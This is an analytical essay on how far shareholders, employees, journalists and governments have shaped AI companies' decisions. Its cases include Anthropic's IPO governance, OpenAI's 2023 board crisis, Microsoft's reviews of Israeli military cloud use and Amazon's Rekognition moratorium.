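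None of these terms rewards caution, and a revenue target could penalize it. If Anthropic held back a model for three months and missed its target, it might lose access to money it had planned to spend on computing. An investor who cared about safety could ask for terms that encourage caution, such as extra time to meet the target when the company delays a release because of a failed safety test, or a requirement that the investor receive outside evaluators' reports before each payment.

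Refusing to invest works only if the company can't easily find the money elsewhere. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the November sale, so one fund's refusal will have little effect. That may change, because Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with about $71 billion due in the year to September 2027. If it has to raise money again in a worse market, a few large investors could demand much more.

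Ordinary shareholders can ask about these contracts through the listed companies that signed them. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, and each has put billions of dollars into an AI developer. A pension fund could ask Amazon to report what it knows about safety testing at Anthropic and whether its investment terms discourage delay. Amazon might object that the request concerns ordinary business, but it could not easily argue that its stake, worth around $200 billion, is too small to matter.

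### How investors helped to bring back Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's investors had almost no formal rights over its board. The non-profit's directors controlled the business, and Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company without getting a board seat. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft announced it would hire him and his colleague Greg Brockman to run a new research team, and was ready to take OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because an investor had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed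 him left.

The directors had the legal right to do what they did, but their decision meant little if the staff and the computing power could move to Microsoft. Investors won with the help of the employees' threat to leave, which probably mattered more than the investors' own pressure. But Microsoft's offer made that threat believable because it gave the staff somewhere to go together.

An independent review later found that OpenAI's board had removed its chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not over concerns about AI safety. Investors might reasonably have objected to any board that removed a successful chief executive without a full explanation. The case is still alarming for anyone who relies on a non-profit or a trust to stop a dangerous project, because investors could use the same methods against a board that had acted for safety reasons.

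Anthropic's structure might not prevent a repeat of what happened at OpenAI, where executives and staff had to threaten to leave to get their way. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive. But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees could then overrule the trust by a formal vote, without needing to threaten to leave.

### Whether insulation makes these companies safer

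Two people familiar with Anthropic's plan told The Information that the company designed the founders' extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholder pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). The case for these votes is much the same as the case for founder control at Alphabet. If Anthropic delayed a model at a cost of $20 billion, ordinary shareholders might well try to replace the directors responsible, but they would fail under the present structure.

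If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, they also have less to gain from profit than most controlling shareholders. But each founder's remaining shares would still be worth about $4 billion at the offering price, and the founders would keep control after giving up most of their exposure to the company's losses.

Critics answer that the structure protects the company's leaders whatever they decide. While it was private and the trust was in place, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause. If the founders came to care more about winning than about safety, public shareholders could not remove them, and employees might share the founders' view. The trust is the remaining check, but the founders helped choose its first members. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Anthropic has also used an exemption from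 Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominations committee. Trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee.

The critics are right that nobody outside can correct a mistake, but giving public shareholders more votes probably wouldn't fix that, since few of them have shown any wish to slow AI down. It would be better to strengthen the people responsible for oversight. Anthropic could give its safety and risk committee a written power to halt releases, as OpenAI's committee already has, and let the trustees hire their own technical experts.

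Protection from shareholder votes also doesn't remove other commercial pressures. Anthropic still has to pay for computing, satisfy customers and keep up with competitors, and its largest backers can attach conditions to their money without casting a vote. Shareholders could not vote out OpenAI's directors in 2023, but when the board fired Sam Altman that November, pressure from employees and investors led it to agree to his return four days later.

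## Judging whether a campaign changed anything

Investors wanted Sam Altman back at OpenAI and he returned, but the employees' threat to leave probably did more to bring him back. Most claims of success in shareholder campaigns raise the same difficulty. A company changes something after investors complain and the investors take credit, although staff, journalists and regulators had often complained too. Four questions help to separate a real success from a coincidence:

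1. Did the company do what the investors asked?
2. Did it act after they began to press?
3. Would it have acted anyway?
4. Did the change reduce risk?

Companies often announce something close to a request without meeting it, so it helps to compare the request's exact wording with what the company did. Dates are easy to check, but a company that made a change after a vote may have planned it before the vote.

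Nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign. The best clues are what similar companies did, how the company treated the same request earlier, and what else had changed just before it acted. Judging the effect on risk means naming the harm and asking whether it became less likely overall, because a customer that one company turns away may go to a competitor.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

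Microsoft's reviews of how the Israeli military used its technology are the best-documented case, since the company and its critics both published dated accounts.

- February 2025: The Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023, according to a later AP article in Fortune.
- 15 May 2025: Microsoft (2025) responded to concerns from employees and the public. It said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its AI or Azure, its cloud service, to harm people in Gaza.
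- 1 July 2025: About 60 shareholders filed their request for a report on whether Microsoft's human rights checks prevent misuse by customers. The Quaker organisation AFSC announced the filing three weeks later, in AFSC's *Unprecedented investor action demands Microsoft answer for reported involvement in Gaza genocide* (2025).
- 6 August 2025: The Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure.
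- 15 August 2025: Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, and promised to publish the factual findings.
- August 2025: Current and former employees and local activists set up a protest camp at Microsoft's headquarters.
- 25 September 2025: Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.
- 5 December 2025: The shareholders' proposal got 26.3% of the vote.
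- 4 June 2026: Microsoft said the inquiry was complete and announced new controls, as Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, reported.

Microsoft did only part of what the shareholders asked. They wanted an assessment of whether its checks catch misuse by customers in general, but Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* covers an investigation of one customer and otherwise describes the company's human rights programme. Microsoft says it reviews these risks continuously. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says Microsoft broke its promise to share the factual findings, since the summary doesn't explain, for example, whether the military used the stored calls to choose targets. Protesters wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, and organisers were still demanding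 that a year later, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

The timing suggests that the press influenced Microsoft more than the shareholders did. Microsoft's public position did not change in the five weeks between the shareholders' filing and the Guardian's article. The company ordered the second review within nine days of the article and cut off the services twelve weeks after the filing.

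Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also credited the Guardian. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff, he thanked the paper for its reporting and did not mention shareholders. He explained that some of the paper's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without looking at a customer's files. Microsoft has a reason to prefer this account, because thanking investors or protesters would invite more pressure. But the account is plausible, since more votes would not have given the first review the missing evidence. Microsoft would very probably have cut off the same services even if no shareholder had filed anything.

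European law may have contributed too. The military kept much of the data on servers in the Netherlands, and the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that its conduct could expose Microsoft to legal and regulatory risks in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

Investors have a better claim to some credit for the changes of June 2026. *Risky Business*, the proponents' 2025 appeal to other shareholders, called Microsoft's measures "largely reactive" and asked for a more systematic approach. Several of the changes fit that request. Microsoft is revising how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, and reconsidering what should trigger extra checks. However, the company says it took many of its ideas from Covington. Another change, a way for employees to report concerns anonymously,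 looks more like a response to staff.

The surveillance itself probably did not become less likely. The Guardian later reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the country and had planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance without making Palestinians safer. In Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, rights groups also complained that Microsoft had not said which services it had suspended and which remained active. The new controls may help Microsoft catch the next case earlier, but outsiders cannot yet tell.

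### Amazon's pause on police facial recognition

Amazon's shareholders voted in May 2019 on two proposals about Rekognition, the company's facial recognition service. *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote* (Dastin, 2019) reports that a proposal to stop selling it to government agencies got 2.4% of the vote, while a request for a study of its effects on civil rights and privacy got 27.5%. In a calculation published by Open MIC, the proponents put support for the study at 37% excluding shares controlled by Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive.

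On 27 May 2020, Amazon shareholders voted again on the request for a study, which got 31.9% of the vote, according to PRI. Two weeks later, on 10 June, Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition for a year. In May 2021 it extended the pause until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

Several groups claimed credit for Amazon's one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software. Open MIC's *Shareholders Say Amazon's Moratorium on Facial Recognition Isn't Enough* (2020) attributed it to "intense pressure from shareholders and media justice and civil rights organizations". The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, pointed out that the announcement followed more than two years of its advocacy. Access Now, a digital rights group, credited both civil society and investors, according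 to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* instead says the company hoped to give Congress time to pass rules, and mentions neither investors nor campaigners.

Amazon responded by pausing some sales, but most of the supportive shareholders had voted for a study, and investors were still asking for one after the pause. Stopping sales was closer to the proposal that hardly anyone supported in 2019.

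Amazon's pause came soon after a shareholder vote, but a similar vote a year earlier had led to no such change. By June 2020 the police killing of George Floyd had led to protests across the United States. IBM announced two days before Amazon's pause that it was leaving the facial recognition business, and Microsoft said the day after the pause that it would not sell the technology to US police without a national law, as Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts recounts. The protests and IBM's decision explain the timing of Amazon's pause much better than the vote does, since a vote at Amazon cannot explain what IBM did. Investors and civil liberties groups may still have influenced what Amazon chose to give up, because they had spent two years arguing against sales to police.

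Amazon's pause on police use of its Rekognition software probably reduced one risk, that police would arrest the wrong person after a false face match. The pause was still in force in 2024, but an Amazon spokesperson said it covered only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The magazine checked archived copies of Amazon's terms and found that the limit to criminal investigations first appeared on 26 June 2020, 16 days after the announcement. The FBI was using Rekognition by January 2024, though Amazon said there was no evidence that this violated the pause.

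The pause did not cover foreign armies either. In early 2024 the Israeli military uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition, according to a Guardian investigation described in Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The military analysed the images during the Gaza war, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*.

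Shareholder support kept rising after Amazon acted. A later proposal got 40.7%, according to PRI, and the board responded by citing its existing guidelines and the extended pause. Amazon made its largest concession after a vote of about 32% and conceded little after the larger one, which is further evidence that the votes were not the main cause.

### AI reports and board committees

The table applies the same questions to smaller changes that followed investor pressure. Judgments about what each company would have done anyway are estimates. Holloway describes the last agreement, which was about voting procedure, not AI.

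| What the company did | Did it match the request? | Would it have acted anyway? | Did it reduce AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft commissioned a human rights assessment, agreed in 2021 | Yes, in return for a withdrawn proposal | Probably not | Unclear, since it promised no change in sales |
| Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report, 2024 | Partly | Very probably, as it had promised the White House a report | Little sign of it |
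| Apple published AI principles, 2024 | Partly | Quite possibly, as it was launching new AI features | Little sign of it |
| Alphabet created a risk committee, 2025 | No AI proposal had asked for it | Yes, because a lawsuit settlement required it | Unclear |
| Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights, 2026 | Yes, in a deal with the proponent | Probably not | Not directly |

Investors deserve most credit for the two deals. In each, Microsoft gave a named investor or group something specific, so the link between the request and the result is much clearer than when a company publishes a report months after a vote it did not lose. But neither deal required the company to change an AI product, and none of the board charters changed because of an AI proposal.

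### What research says about shareholder proposals

Researchers who study shareholder proposals also have to work out what would have happened without them. Investors target companies that already have problems, so simply comparing companies that receive proposals with companies that don't can mislead.

In *The Vote is Cast*, Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe (2010) compared proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed. A company where a proposal won 51% of the vote is probably much like one where it won 49%, so if the two then develop differently, the vote is a likely cause. Close votes are also hard to predict, so the share price cannot fully reflect the result before the meeting.

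Cuñat and colleagues applied this method to governance proposals at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US companies. Passing a proposal raised the share price by 1.3% on the day of the vote, after allowing for normal market movements, and they estimated that each measure was worth 2.8% of a company's value. The second figure is larger because passing an advisory proposal makes a company more likely to adopt the measure but doesn't guarantee it. The published version of *The vote is cast* found a bigger reaction at companies with more takeover defences and more institutional shareholders. NBER's *The Effect of Corporate Governance on Shareholder Value* (2011) found that removing takeover defences also led companies to invest less and make fewer acquisitions.

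Studies of environmental and social proposals disagree. Flammer (2015), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, used the same comparison of close votes and found that adopting such a proposal raised a company's value by about 1.8%. Few of these proposals come near a majority, so the estimate depends on a small and unusual group.

Grewal, Serafeim and Yoon (2016), in *Shareholder Activism on Sustainability Issues*, examined 2,665 proposals, most of which failed. Companies tended to improve on the issue raised after investors filed a proposal. This is the most hopeful result for AI campaigners, who rarely win votes. But the study's design is weaker than a comparison of close votes, and a company can often improve its rating on an issue by disclosing more about it.

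In *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance*, David, Bloom and Hillman (2007) found that companies' social performance got worse after shareholders filed proposals, perhaps because managers spent money and effort resisting them. Denes, Karpoff and McWilliams (2017) reviewed 73 studies in *Thirty Years of Shareholder Activism* and concluded that campaigns by investors without large stakes had little or no effect on a company's value. Nearly all AI proposals come from such investors.

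The governance results are a poor guide to AI safety. A board can abolish a takeover defence in one meeting, and anyone can check that it did. Safety testing is ongoing work, which a company can do badly while reporting that all is well. The studies also measure success mainly by share price, so a measure that protected the public at shareholders' expense would count as a failure.

AI proposals have not come close enough to a majority for anyone to repeat the comparison between proposals that narrowly pass and those that narrowly fail. An effect found when support rises from 49% to 51% is almost no evidence of what happens when it rises from 8% to 12%.

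It is also unclear what the finding on investment means for safety. If directors who are more answerable to shareholders spend less, an AI company might build fewer data centres or hire fewer safety researchers.

### Whether the reports are for show

In June 2025, the columnist Parmy Olson argued in *Alphabet's AI critics are asking the wrong questions* that three AI proposals at Alphabet would have achieved little even if they had passed. Each asked the company to examine its own conduct. One covered its use of people's data, another covered bias against religious and political views, and the third covered the human rights effects of its advertising. Olson compared what they would produce to the glossy, unaudited reports that technology companies already publish, and called the proposals "performative activism". She wanted investors to demand independent technical audits before a system's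 release, or to lobby for a regulator that could set standards.

Microsoft's first review is good evidence for her view. In May 2025 the company said publicly that it had found no sign that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. Four months later it had found enough evidence to cut off services. The company-run review had falsely reassured shareholders, and Microsoft corrected it only after journalists found sources elsewhere.

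One good reply from proponents is that many proposals do ask for independent work. A 2020 proposal at Amazon requested an independent study. At Microsoft, an earlier proposal asked the board to commission an independent report on government and defence customers and got 20.4% of the vote, according to PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology*. If Microsoft had agreed, an outsider might have noticed the problem before the Guardian did, but would also have needed information from beyond the company's records.

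They also reply that investors vote for reports and reject limits. At the same 2019 Amazon meeting, the request for a study got more than eleven times as much support as the proposed ban on government sales. A proposal for an audit before every release would probably get fewer votes than a request for a report.

But hiring an outsider doesn't fully answer Olson. Microsoft chose and paid the law firm, Covington, set the rule that nobody would look at the customer's data, and published its own summary. The Decoder points out that the summary does not mention that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business and several other managers had left. Even the audits Olson recommends could have these weaknesses if the company hired the auditor. A useful proposal would therefore ask for the outsider's own text, an account of what it could not examine, and permission for it to publish without the company's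 approval.

Olson is right about most of the AI reports that investors have requested so far. She is less persuasive when she treats the votes as irrelevant, because a proposal can lead a company to disclose facts before anyone votes on it, as Alphabet did when it explained which of its directors oversee AI.

### How investors compare with other sources of pressure

Employees have won a clearer victory over an AI contract than any shareholders have. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how the public learned in March 2018 that Google was working on Project Maven, an AI programme for the US military. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles for its use of AI.

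Google's decision does well on the first three questions of the test. The company did roughly what its staff wanted within about three months of the news, and its competitors made no similar retreat that could explain the decision. Belfield attributes such successes to a shared culture and to employees' bargaining power, because AI specialists were scarce and companies needed them. A shareholder who sells is much easier to replace than a scarce specialist. The effect on risk was less lasting, because Google abandoned the relevant pledges on weapons in 2025 and has since expanded its work for the Pentagon.

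Employees don't always win. Belfield notes that letters against work for US immigration authorities in 2018 were less clearly successful. Microsoft dismissed protesters in 2025 and, according to a Bloomberg report that Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites, asked the FBI for help tracking the protests. Shareholders cannot lose their jobs for filing a proposal, so they can sometimes repeat in public what employees are afraid to say.

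Customers can push companies in the opposite direction from safety campaigners. Israel's defence ministry has moved large parts of its cloud computing to Amazon and Google, according to Globes, and wants a smaller contract with Microsoft. Microsoft probably lost business to these competitors by limiting its services. A developer that refused to sell a dangerous AI capability could lose customers in the same way.

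Courts and governments can remove that problem by binding every competitor, or at least by making a promise enforceable. Alphabet's risk committee exists because of a settlement that a court can enforce. Amazon and Microsoft both said in 2020 that they wanted legislation on facial recognition, and the ACLU urged lawmakers to end police use of the technology whichever company sold it, a rule that investors have no power to impose.

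Large companies can also ignore investors. After the 2023 meetings, Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* reported that neither Amazon nor Alphabet had contacted Open MIC about any of the proposals it supported, and that votes for most repeated proposals had slipped. Open MIC also noticed unusually high abstentions on some proposals and suspected that companies were asking investors to abstain. The account is unusually frank for a group that depends on shareholder campaigns.

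### Whether shareholders have affected catastrophic risk

No known safety framework, test for dangerous abilities or decision to delay a model resulted from a shareholder campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in 2023, when neither company had public shareholders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised governments that they would publish their own. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did so in early 2025, around the deadline they had accepted. Government pressure and the example of competitors are enough to explain these later frameworks.

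No campaigner appears to have claimed credit for changing a test or a release, though campaigners usually claim their successes quickly, as Open MIC did the day after Amazon's pause. An investor may still have influenced one in a private meeting. The closest result is that Alphabet named outside evaluators of its models in its reply to the 2026 misinformation proposal. The reply gave shareholders some information about tests that Alphabet was already running, but there is no sign that it led to a new one.

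This record mostly reflects a lack of attempts, so it doesn't show that a proposal about catastrophic risk would fail. But campaigners who expect results are relying on evidence from other subjects, where investors' influence was usually small or hard to separate from everyone else's.

A future campaign could make its effect easier to judge by recording, before filing its proposal, which tests the company already runs and what it has promised regulators. Suppose investors asked for outside testing of a particular biological danger, the company refused, and it began the tests a year later although no law had changed and no competitor had done the same. The investors would have a strong claim to have caused the change. To show that the change reduced risk, they would still need evidence that the tests had found a problem and that the company had fixed it or held the model back.
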